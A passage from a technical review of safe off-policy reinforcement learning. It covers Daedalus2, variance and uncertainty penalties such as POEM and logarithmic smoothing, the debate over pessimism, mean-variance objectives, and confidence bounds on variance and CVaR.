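*Daedalus2* keeps its test data from one safety test to the next. It also uses them, together with the training set, to compare the values of g for certified policies and new candidates. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted returns in the test set may then no longer be unbiased estimates of the candidate's expected return. They still recommend Daedalus2, arguing that a single pass-or-fail result can have only a small influence on later candidates, while a growing test set makes the bounds much tighter. With the exact bound, Daedalus2 keeps its guarantee until the first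 change of policy, because until then all the data come from the initial policy whatever the test results. After that, its safety depends on the influence being small, which nobody has proved for this algorithm.

In the experiments with Daedalus2, the few wrong certifications (below 0.6%) were all in mountain car. There were none in the maze or the advertising problem, but the advertising result comes from only ten trials.

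Improving the policy repeatedly made better use of the data than a single search and test. With 200 mountain car trajectories and an approximate bound, the single search and test reached an average normalised return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached 0.7 to 0.86. Thomas and colleagues explain that data from a better policy give tighter bounds on policies that are better still. Daedalus2 also tests several candidates, so failing one test matters less. Cross-validation helped mainly at the beginning, and the 2015 experiments used it only until the first improvement. Using it after that took much longer and improved the results little.

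**Errors over many rounds.** The guarantee for Daedalus applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the chance of certifying at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ, as the dissertation states. The same is true for k candidates tested on one log. The 2015 paper gives 2δ for any number of rounds, which must be a mistake. If each of ten rounds had an independent 5% chance of certifying a bad policy, the chance of at least one such error would be about 40%, while 2δ would be 10%.

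The difference matters to a company that updates its policy every week. After 20 rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing about the full year. To keep the total risk over 52 rounds at 5%, the company could test each candidate at an error level of about 0.001. With the t-test, this would make the margin almost twice as wide and cause many more candidates to fail.

### Changing only some of the decisions

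Mixing with the initial policy weakens every change by the same proportion, including changes the data clearly support. Sawarni and colleagues instead keep the old decision wherever the evidence is unclear and change the rest completely. Their method is for single-step problems with two options, such as whether to send a customer an offer.

The method first finds the policy with the highest estimated return and all the policies with estimates close to it. For each of these, it creates a version of the leading policy that makes no decision where the two disagree. It then chooses among these versions on fresh data from the training set, scoring each undecided case as the average result of the two options plus a small bonus. Finally, it uses the old policy's decisions for the undecided cases. A larger bonus leaves more cases undecided and keeps the candidate closer to the old policy. Sawarni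 and colleagues use five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, to produce five candidates, which they test in turn.

The test measures the difference between the candidate and the old policy. Customers for whom both make the same decision contribute zero to that difference, so the noise comes from the customers whose decision changes. Suppose an offer would help a quarter of the customers and make no difference on average to the others. Changing the decision only for that quarter, rather than for everyone, would keep the whole gain and, if the noise is similar for all customers, halve the standard error. The ideal score rises because the candidate is more likely to pass and has the same expected return.

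Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using the t-test and the other a bound based on capped returns. They also compared it with a simple alternative that submits the policy with the highest estimated return, without considering the test. The data were synthetic, with five features per customer and a treatment effect that depended on two of those features. Log sizes ranged from 200 to 5,000, and the experiments varied the amount of noise and the gap between the old policy and the best one.

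With 1,000 or more observations, the new method found improvements more often than the others. Across different gaps, it also had the largest average gain among accepted policies. With 500 or fewer observations, the simple alternative did best, perhaps partly because it tests one candidate at an error level of 0.05, while the new method tests each of its five at 0.01, which makes the margin about 40% wider.

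The simple alternative also beat the 2015 algorithm on small logs, which is more surprising because predicting the test result should matter most there. This doesn't show that the prediction is useless. The simple alternative was tested on its difference from the old policy, a comparison in which much of the noise can cancel, whereas the 2015 algorithm as published tests a policy's return against a fixed baseline. Sawarni and colleagues distinguish their two versions of the 2015 algorithm only by the bounds, so the results cannot separate the effect of the search from that of the test. The number of repetitions is also uncertain, since the main text gives 100 per setting and the appendix 500. The experiments also had only one step, so importance weights could not grow as they do in long runs, the situation that mixing with the initial policy was designed for.

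## Penalising uncertainty in the estimate

The searches described so far rank policies by an estimated return and deal with its noise separately, by predicting the test result or by staying close to the old policy. A search can also subtract an allowance for noise from the estimate itself:

$$g(\pi)=\hat\rho(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{V(\pi)}{n}}$$

Here ρ̂(π) is the average of the n weighted returns, V(π) is their sample variance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate, so it shrinks as the log grows, whereas a penalty on the run-to-run variation in returns would not. Researchers call it *greedy* to choose a policy by the plain estimate and *pessimistic* to choose one by the penalised score.

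### Deriving the penalty from a confidence bound

The penalty comes from the *empirical Bernstein inequality*. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version with improved constants. For n independent values between 0 and b, with average X̄ and sample variance V, the true mean is at least

$$\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

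with probability at least 1 − δ. (They state it as an upper bound on a loss between 0 and 1, which is the same inequality turned round and rescaled.) The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, which has a similar form but contains the true variance. Nobody knows the true variance, so Maurer and Pontil show that the sample standard deviation is rarely far below the true one and put it in instead. Each of the two steps may fail with probability δ/2, hence the 2 in ln(2/δ).

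The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound subtracts the same margin from the estimated return of every policy with the same largest possible return, so it can't change how those policies rank. For 1,000 values between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.039. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017 if the variance is 0.01 and 0.052 if the variance is 0.25, which is about the largest variance possible.

The last term of the inequality is the same for every policy with the same b, so dropping it doesn't change their ranking. This leaves the penalised score with λ = √(2 ln(2/δ)), which is 2.72 at δ = 0.05.

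The 2015 paper already included a penalty for uncertainty. The exact bound in its safety test subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation divided by √m, and the t-test bound is the penalised score with λ at about 1.65. But Thomas and colleagues used these bounds to predict which candidates would pass, and ranked those candidates by an estimate without the penalty.

Suppose policy A has an estimate of 0.60 and a sample variance of 25, while policy B has an estimate of 0.55 and a sample variance of 1.

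| Trajectories | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.52 | B |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 0.17 | 0.46 | B |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | A |
| 100,000 | 2.72 | 0.56 | 0.54 | A |

With 1,000 trajectories, the choice switches away from A at a λ of about 0.40. With λ = 1, it switches back to A at 6,400 trajectories, and with λ = 2.72, at about 47,000.

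### When the best policy has a low variance

Maurer and Pontil call selection by this score *sample variance penalisation*. They prove that, for returns between 0 and 1 and a suitable λ, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{32V^*\ln(3M/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{22\ln(3M/\delta)}{n-1}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. V\* is the true variance of the best policy, and M measures how many meaningfully different policies the search covers. If V\* is positive, the shortfall (statisticians call it the *excess risk*) falls as 1/√n, so a hundred times more data reduces it tenfold. If V\* is zero, the first term vanishes and the same data reduce it about a hundredfold.

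Their example of the difference has two policies. The first always earns 0.50, and the second earns 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. After 100 trials, the greedy rule wrongly picks the second policy about 13% of the time. After 10,000 trials it almost never would, but it would still pick the second policy about 16% of the time if that policy's success probability were 0.495. With a hundred times more data, the gap at which mistakes remain common is ten times smaller, which is the 1/√n rate. With 100 trials and λ = 2.72, the penalised score takes nothing off the first policy and about 0.13 off the second. The second policy then needs at least 64 successes to be chosen, which happens in about one in 10,000 logs when its success probability is 0.45.

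But the same penalty leads to worse choices if the noisy policy is the better one. If its success probability is 0.55, the greedy rule picks it 82% of the time and the penalised score only 4%.

The penalty does harm when better options have larger variances, as Maurer and Pontil acknowledge. They consider this "a somewhat unnatural situation", but it is quite natural when the estimates come from importance sampling. A policy much better than the old one usually behaves differently from it, which makes its weighted returns noisier.

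Their experiment left out this complication. They drew 500 options at random, with means between 0.25 and 0.75 and standard deviations between 0 and 0.25, independently of each other. Over 10,000 such problems, with samples of 10 to 500, the penalised score with λ = 2.5 consistently had a smaller shortfall than the greedy rule. They describe the advantage as small compared with the loss of even the best options.

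### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, extended the penalty to logged data. They work with single-step problems, cap the importance weights at a constant M, and pick the policy with the best penalised estimate. The penalty accounts for the noisier estimates of policies that differ from the one that collected the data.

Their algorithm, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), searches over policies that give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Fast optimisers update the policy from a few logged examples at a time, which only works if the objective is a sum over examples. The penalty breaks this condition because it contains the square root of a variance. POEM replaces the square root with an upper bound that is a sum over examples, and recomputes the bound after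 each pass through the data.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which an item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of each dataset, sampled labels from it, and recorded how many labels were wrong but not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item on new data, over ten runs. "Batch" and "stochastic" are two optimisers.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
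|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| No penalty, batch | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM, batch | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| No penalty, stochastic | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, stochastic | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
| Trained on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The penalty helped in all eight comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. The improvements ranged from 0.3% on LYRL with the batch optimiser to 25% on Scene with the stochastic one. Better selection probably does not explain all of the 25%. Without the penalty, the two optimisers reached very different results on Scene (1.193 and 1.519), so the penalty may have helped the stochastic optimiser avoid a poor solution.

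Too strong a penalty can favour a policy about which the log contains no evidence. A policy that never takes any of the logged actions has weighted returns of zero throughout, so its estimate, variance and score are all zero. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, A's score becomes negative at a λ of about 3.8 and B's at about 17.4, after which such a policy scores higher than both. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore advise keeping λ small enough that the old policy still scores better than zero.

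The rewards must be scaled so that none is negative. Otherwise a policy could raise its estimated reward by avoiding the logged actions, even without a penalty.

### Other forms of the penalty

*Distributionally robust* methods reach nearly the same score by a different route. They give each trajectory a weight q_i, starting from 1, and ask how low the average could go if the weights changed a little:

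$$\min_{q}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_iX_i\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i q_i=n,\quad\sum_i(q_i-1)^2\le\lambda^2,\quad q_i\ge 0$$

X_i is the weighted return of trajectory i. The worst choice of q lowers the weights of high returns and raises the weights of low ones, in proportion to their distance from the average. The result equals the penalised score, apart from a factor very close to 1, as long as no q_i would have to be negative. With λ = 1 and 1,000 trajectories, a typical weight changes by about 3%. The two scores differ when a few enormous values dominate. The penalised score can then fall far below zero, but the robust score never falls below the lowest weighted return in the log. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) credits Duchi and Namkoong with turning the variance penalty into a form that computers can optimise efficiently.

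*Logarithmic smoothing* is a more recent alternative from Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*. It shrinks each weighted return before averaging:

$$\text{LS}(\pi)=\frac{1}{\eta n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\big(1+\eta X_i\big)$$

With η = 0.1, a weighted return of 1 counts as 0.95, a weighted return of 10 as 6.9, and a weighted return of 1,000 as only 46. Expanding the logarithm gives the plain average of the weighted returns minus η/2 times the average of their squares, plus smaller corrections. The formula therefore penalises variance without computing it.

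A lower bound follows in a few lines. The average of 1 + ηX is 1 + ηρ, which is at most e^{ηρ}. Multiplying over n independent trajectories gives a product whose average is at most e^{nηρ}. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds e^{nηρ}/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn gives

$$\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\text{LS}(\pi)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest possible weighted return, which was above a billion for mountain car, does not appear. Sakhi and colleagues work with single-step problems, but this argument needs only independent weighted returns that are never negative. The final term is the same for every policy, so ranking by LS and ranking by the lower bound give the same order.

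On one dataset with 256 logged examples, the smoothed bound differed from the true value by 36% and the empirical Bernstein bound by 92%. With 16,384 examples, the differences were 3.5% and 14%. Sakhi and colleagues also had each method choose between a faulty old policy, an ideal one and two policies learned from the log, in 110 scenarios. Methods that used plain estimates sometimes chose a policy worse than the old one. The pessimistic methods never did, though zero cases in 110 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Among the pessimistic methods, smoothing chose the best policy most often, and it did so about as often as weighted importance sampling.

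Sakhi and colleagues also give a *PAC-Bayesian* version, in which a policy is a probability distribution Q over settings of a decision rule. They subtract from the score a term proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a reference distribution P fixed in advance. P usually represents the old policy, so this term explicitly penalises moving away from it.

For ranked lists such as search results, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) bases the penalty on *exposure*, the share of users' attention that each document receives. The method bounds the variance using the difference in exposure between the new ranking and the current one. Optimising the resulting lower bound gives, with high probability, a ranking no worse than the current one, provided that the assumed model of how people click is right. The guarantee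 fails if this model is wrong, so Gupta also proposes proximal ranking policy optimization, whose safety does not depend on a click model.

### Fewer lucky winners

The penalty counteracts the optimiser's curse, where the policy with the highest estimated value may have come out on top by luck. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares such lucky winners to poor archers who hit the bullseye with their one trial shot.

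Suppose that B competes with 20 policies whose true value is 0.50 and whose estimates are as noisy as A's. B's true value and its estimate are both 0.55, and there are 1,000 trajectories. If the 20 estimates are independent and normally distributed, the chance that one of the worse policies wins is as follows.

| λ | Chance that a worse policy wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2.72 | 12% |
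| 3.67 | 1% |

Setting λ = 1 was enough for B to beat A when A was the only rival, but it barely helps against 20 rivals like A. The value λ = 3.67 comes from the version of the inequality that holds for all 21 policies at once, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(42/δ).

The penalty is also effective against the overfitting in the ten-run example of the previous section, where the candidate copied the actions of the best run and all the other weights were zero. When one run supplies the whole estimate, its standard error is exactly equal to the estimate, so the score is (1 − λ) times the estimate. Any λ above 1 makes it negative. If several runs contribute equally, a λ of 2.72 requires at least eight of them for a positive score in a large log. (The 2015 prediction missed this because it divided the variance by the size of the larger test set.)

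### A pull towards the old policy

Every importance weight is 1 under the old policy, so its estimate is unusually precise. The penalised score therefore favours policies that resemble the old policy.

In the single-step advertising case, advertisement a has a click rate of 2% and b has a rate of 4%. The old policy shows b to 20% of visitors and gets 24 clicks per 1,000 visitors, while the best policy shows b to everyone and gets 40. With λ = 2.72 and a log of 1,000 visitors that reflects these rates exactly, the best-scoring policy shows b to only 29% of visitors and gets 25.8 clicks per 1,000, so the company misses nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement. With 10,000 visitors in the log, the best-scoring policy at the same λ always shows b.

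Swaminathan and Joachims saw something similar when they made the logging policy almost deterministic. POEM then did no better than always taking the logging policy's most likely action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general drawback that a pessimistic policy avoids whatever the log covers poorly, even if the true value of what it avoids might be high.

Repeated updates can reduce this drawback, because each new policy collects data about its own behaviour. Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, varied the number of updates while holding the total amount of data fixed. On an image dataset with 100 classes, the average reward was 0.20 when all the data came from the initial policy and 0.51 with 100 updates. They also introduced an adjusted score that measures improvement over the earlier policies, which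 raised the average reward with 100 updates to 0.56.

In the same paper, a sequential successor to counterfactual risk minimisation was too conservative in the early rounds and lagged behind the other methods. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the successor learned only from the latest batch of data while the other methods reused all earlier batches as well.

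### The debate over pessimism

The main argument for pessimism, mentioned earlier, is that it needs good data about only one policy. Jin and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that each policy's estimate is within u(π) of its true value, for all policies at once, and that the search maximises ρ̂(π) − u(π). If π\* is the best policy in the search and π′ the chosen one, then

$$\rho(\pi')\ge\hat\rho(\pi')-u(\pi')\ge\hat\rho(\pi^*)-u(\pi^*)\ge\rho(\pi^*)-2u(\pi^*)$$

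The loss from the pessimistic choice is at most twice the best policy's margin, whereas the earlier 2ε bound for a greedy search depends on the worst-estimated policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that even if the log covers the best policy badly, the pessimistic choice is nearly as good as any policy the log covers well.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether this makes pessimism the right choice. They studied a log with n_i trials of each option i and a family of rules that pick the highest value of

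$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where μ̂_i is the option's average reward. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic, meaning that it favours options with little data. They proved that every rule in the family, within a wide range of α, has nearly the best possible worst-case loss. That loss depends on the option with the fewest trials, whichever rule is used.

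The rules still behave very differently on particular problems. A pessimistic rule will choose a good option if the log contains many trials of it. An optimistic rule does better when the log contains many trials of every bad option and few of the good ones, because it favours options with few trials. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. A rule that does well on one problem must do arbitrarily worse than another reasonable rule on some other problem.

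They still found two reasons to prefer pessimism. First, optimism requires the log to cover all the bad options, while pessimism requires it to cover just one good option, which is usually a weaker requirement. If the log covers a random five out of ten options well, their loss bound is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, this is guaranteed in only half of cases. Simulations showed the same pattern. Second, the pessimistic rule loses little on problems where the best option's value is easy to estimate, which is not true of the greedy and optimistic rules.

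Pessimism suits a company whose old policy works reasonably well, since the company's log then covers at least one decent policy. The company is in a worse position if the old policy was poor and rarely tried anything good.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that there is more than one way to be cautious. Suppose one policy's return is certain to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.3 and 1.0. Maximising the worst possible return selects the first. But if the company wants to limit how much it could lose by choosing wrongly, it should select the second, which could be at most 0.3 worse than the first, whereas the first could be 0.6 worse than the second.

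The most recent challenge comes from Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution over how good each action is. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a greedy policy did better than a pessimistic one on average over synthetic problems drawn from the prior. This is consistent with the argument about lucky winners, because a Bayesian estimate already discounts noise. If the company expects policies to earn about 0.50, give or take 0.10, then with 1,000 trajectories A's estimate shrinks from 0.60 to 0.53 and B's from 0.55 to just under 0.55, so B wins without a penalty.

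With a prior centred on 0.60, though, A's estimate stays at 0.60 and A is chosen. A prior can favour or disfavour the noisier policy, whereas a variance penalty always disfavours it. The Bayesian result therefore depends on having a suitable prior, which the experiment guaranteed by drawing its problems from that prior. The result is also an average over many problems, and a company that faces one decision may care more about avoiding a bad outcome.

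### Why a high score is not a certificate

With 1,000 trajectories and λ = 2.72, B's score is 0.46. The score omits the last term of the empirical Bernstein inequality, so it is not a 95% lower bound on B's return. If the weighted returns could be as high as 100, that term is 0.86 and the actual bound is −0.40. Omitting the term does no harm when ranking policies, but certifying a policy requires the full bound.

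The inequality also applies only to a policy chosen in advance, whereas a search picks the highest-scoring policy from many. To cover every policy in a set of 1,000, λ would have to rise from 2.72 to 4.60, and the last term would nearly triple. A search over continuous parameters needs a larger value, which depends on how varied the policies are. Jin and colleagues derive such a value for single-step problems. For 10,000 observations, two actions and a fairly simple set of policies (with a Natarajan dimension, the usual measure of variety, of 5), their theorem multiplies its measure of noise by about 108. Even if the logged actions match a policy's actions half the time, its penalty is then about 1.5, which is more than the maximum return of 1.

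Researchers therefore usually tune the penalty instead. Swaminathan and Joachims kept a quarter of the log for validation, tried values of λ across a millionfold range, and chose the one whose policy had the best plain estimate. Jin and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation for their penalty. Tuning is a sensible way to find a good policy, but a λ chosen for its results does not correspond to any error level δ. A company can still tune λ freely on the training set and submit the resulting policy to the safety test, since the proof for the two-step algorithm holds for any selection objective.

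Some penalised scores give a valid bound for every policy at once. The PAC-Bayesian version of logarithmic smoothing is one, provided the company fixes η and the reference distribution before looking at the data. Sakhi and colleagues tried it in 200 scenarios and measured improvements as a share of the gap between the old policy and a perfect one. On average, the bound guaranteed 26% of that gap, and the selected policies achieved 37%.

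## Penalising variability in the returns

A penalty on the standard error shrinks as the log grows. Some users want a penalty that remains however large the log is, because they would accept a lower average return in exchange for returns that vary less from run to run.

In *Lecture 12*, Brunskill (2018) compares two policies as an extreme example. One earns a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, averaging 1,000. The other earns 999 or 1,000 with equal probability, averaging 999.5. The first has the higher expected return, but almost everyone would choose the second for a single run.

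How much the variation matters depends on who bears it. If a company has a million independent visitors, their average return has a standard deviation a thousand times smaller than that of a single return. A patient, however, gets only one outcome and cannot average it with anyone else's. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Berkeley, argues that the expected return is the wrong objective when performance depends on one-off returns, because the law of large numbers then does not apply.

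### The mean-variance score

The *return variance*, σ²(π), is the average squared distance between the return of a run and the policy's expected return. The *mean-variance score* subtracts a multiple of it:

$$g(\pi)=\hat\rho(\pi)-\lambda\,\hat\sigma^2(\pi)$$

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed it in 1952 for choosing investments. The penalty on estimation error divides the variance by n, but this formula does not.

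Suppose the baseline is 0.50. Policy A returns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.70 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Policy B always returns 0.60, and policy C always returns 0.45.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

B scores higher than A when λ exceeds 0.10/0.21, or about 0.48, however much data the company has. The penalty on estimation error, by contrast, shrinks with more data. With 100 runs of each policy and a multiplier of 2.72, it lowers A's estimate by 0.125, and B scores higher. With 1,000 runs it lowers A's estimate by only 0.039, and A scores higher.

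C never scores higher than B, but the search may not include B. In that case, a λ above 0.25/0.21 (about 1.19) ranks C over A, although C's expected return is below the baseline. The constraint on expected return excludes C whatever its score. To avoid wasting its one test on C, the search should apply the score only to candidates it predicts will pass, as the 2015 search does.

In medicine, the variance also combines chance in each patient's outcome with differences between patients, which a doctor would want to separate. Policy A could be a treatment that gives every patient a 70% chance of recovery, or one that always works for 70% of patients and never for the rest. The return variance is 0.21 either way. In the second case, finding out who responds would help more than switching everyone to B.

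### Why reweighting gives the wrong variance

A company that could run a new policy could calculate the variance of the policy's returns, but estimating that variance from another policy's data is harder. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) show in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* that the obvious methods fail even in a tiny example.

Action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The old policy chooses between them with equal probability, and the new policy always chooses a, so its return is always 1, with zero variance. The importance weight is 2 for a and 0 for b, so the weighted returns are 2 and 0. Their average is 1, which matches the new policy's return, but their variance is also 1. No policy with returns between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25. More data would not correct the variance, because the weighted returns would still be a mixture of 2s and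 0s.

Importance weights correct the average of whatever they multiply, but squaring a weighted return also squares the weight, which then no longer makes the correction. A second method therefore squares only the difference between each return and the estimated mean, then applies the weight once. This estimate converges to the true variance, but it is biased in small samples because the estimated mean uses the same weights.

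The solution that Chandak and colleagues propose starts from the identity that the variance equals the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Weighting the squared returns gives an unbiased estimate of the first part. For the second part, they split the log into two halves, estimate the mean separately in each, and multiply the two estimates:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i^2-\Big(\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{i\in D_1}w_iR_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i\in D_2}w_iR_i\Big)$$

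Squaring a single estimate also squares its error, and the squared error is never negative, so it biases the result upward. Multiplying the estimates from the two halves, called *double sampling*, avoids this because their errors are independent and the product of those errors averages zero. The table gives all three estimates for logs of two runs.

| Log | Probability | Variance of weighted returns | Weighted squared distances | Double sampling |
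|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | 25% | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| one of each | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b and b | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only double sampling gives the true variance of zero on average, but its estimates can be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would reintroduce a bias, which is 0.5 here. Keeping them raises a policy's score, because the objective subtracts the variance. A search over many policies would therefore tend to select those whose variance estimates from the log happen to be too low, just as it selects those whose mean estimates happen to be too high.

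For longer runs, Chandak and colleagues also adapt per-decision importance sampling into what they call *coupled-decision importance sampling*. A squared return expands into products of pairs of rewards, and each product needs the probability ratios only up to the later of its two steps. For example, if a visitor clicks on the first and third advertisements in a twenty-step run, the product of those two clicks needs only the first three ratios.

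### Bounding the variance

Enforcing a safety limit on the variance of returns requires an upper confidence bound on that variance. Chandak and colleagues obtain one by subtracting a lower bound on the square of the mean return from an upper bound on the average squared return. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, the variance bound fails with probability at most δ.

Policy A's returns are all 0 or 1, so its average return and average squared return are both 0.70. If the bounds on both averages have a margin of 0.04, the upper bound on the variance is 0.74 − 0.66², or about 0.30. This bound is useless because the variance of returns between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. With margins of 0.01, the bound is 0.71 − 0.69², or about 0.23, while the true variance is 0.21. Margins that small require about 8,000 runs, even with data from A itself and a normal approximation.

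Importance sampling adds another difficulty, because capping large weighted returns, as Thomas and colleagues do, keeps a lower bound valid but not an upper one. Chandak and colleagues solve this by subtracting the largest possible return before weighting. If that maximum is 1, a return of 0.3 with a weight of 100 becomes (0.3 − 1) × 100 = −70. The extreme values are now all negative, so limiting their magnitude can only raise the average, and an upper bound remains valid. Because the weights average 1, adding the maximum back at the end restores the original quantity.

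The experiments ran 100 trials each on simulators of diabetes treatment and online recommendations and on a small grid maze. The double-sampling estimate centred on the true variance in all three, while the variance of the weighted returns was too far off to fit on the charts. The exact intervals were wide, and the approximate bootstrap intervals were narrower.

These were fairly easy cases for importance sampling. In the recommendation task and the maze, the old policy was an equal mixture of the new policy and random choice, so no single probability ratio could exceed 2. The recommendation task had only one step, and the diabetes task effectively had one.

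### What a test of the average leaves open

The safety requirement applies only to a policy's average return, so a correctly certified policy may still have rare terrible runs. Suppose policy D returns 0.70 in 98% of runs and 0 in the other 2%, while policy E returns 0.50 or 0.90 with equal probability.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Average of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 |
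| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

All four policies have expected returns well above the baseline of 0.50. If a return of 0 means that a patient dies, one patient in fifty dies under D, yet a test on the average return would not reject it. A limit on variance might not help either, because D has a quarter of the variance of E, which never returns less than 0.50. A hospital worried about deaths should therefore limit the worst outcomes directly.

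The last column is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 5% level. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a way to bound it from logged data, together with the mean, the variance and the median. Their method estimates the whole distribution of returns. For any value x, the estimated probability of a return of at most x is the total weight of the logged runs with such returns, divided by n:

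$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,R_i\le x}w_i$$

They calculate confidence bounds on this probability at several values of x. Because the true probability never falls as x rises, these bounds also limit it everywhere in between. Together, they form a band that contains the entire distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The lowest CVaR of any distribution inside the band is then a valid lower bound on the true CVaR, and the same band gives bounds on all the other quantities at once.

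Despite this generality, the new bound on the variance often needed about a tenth of the data required by the specialised bound from the same year. The variance and CVaR still took more data than the median, because both depend heavily on rare returns.

A company can require a candidate to pass one test on its mean and another on its worst outcomes, each at δ = 0.05. The chance of returning a policy that breaks either limit is still at most 5%, because such a policy would have to pass the test for the limit it breaks. Good candidates must also pass both tests, so more of them will fail than with one test.

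Estimating how often rare events happen also takes a lot of data. Even if the company could run the new policy, it would need about 3,000 runs without a disaster to conclude with 95% confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one run in a thousand. A mean-variance score only makes the search more likely to submit a policy with steady returns, and doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

### Objections to variance as a measure of risk

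A variance penalty counts a return above the mean as heavily as one equally far below it. Suppose a policy returns 0.60 in 90% of runs and 1 in the other 10%. It is never worse than B and sometimes much better. Its mean is 0.64 and its variance is 0.0144, so B has the higher mean-variance score once λ exceeds 2.8.

The right λ also depends on the units of the reward. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the mean by that constant but the variance by its square. On a scale from 0 to 100, A has a mean of 70 and a variance of 2,100, so B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.0048 instead of 0.48. Penalising the standard deviation would avoid this problem.

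A more serious objection applies to sequential decisions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that someone who has been lucky early on may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, an agent can stop with nothing or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it can choose a certain reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2. If the variance must be zero, the best policy is to take the 1 after losing the gamble and refuse it after winning, so that the total is always 1. The mean-variance score ranks this wasteful policy above always choosing 1 when λ is above 2.

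Such a plan is also *time-inconsistent*. After a win, neither of the remaining choices has any variance, so someone who recalculated at that point would take the extra 1 and abandon the plan. Standard planning methods work backwards from the last decision and assume that later choices stay optimal. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) attributes the failure to the nonlinear variance term, because the overall mean is an average of the later means, but the overall variance is not generally an average of the later variances.

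The problem is also computationally hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In their proof, each run either ends at once with a total of 0 or goes through a list of numbers, each of which the policy must add or subtract. The variance is zero only if the second kind of run also totals 0, so the policy must split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, a problem known to be hard when the list is long.

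A company choosing among ten finished policies can ignore most of this, since it only has to calculate ten scores. The difficulty arises when an algorithm builds a policy step by step. Some algorithms make the task easier by penalising the variance of the individual rewards within a run, but Luo and colleagues show that this can penalise a policy whose return never varies. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a positive reward. A safe route always gives the same total, so its return variance is zero. Yet its reward variance is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36 when the goal reward is 20, only because the goal reward differs from the step reward.

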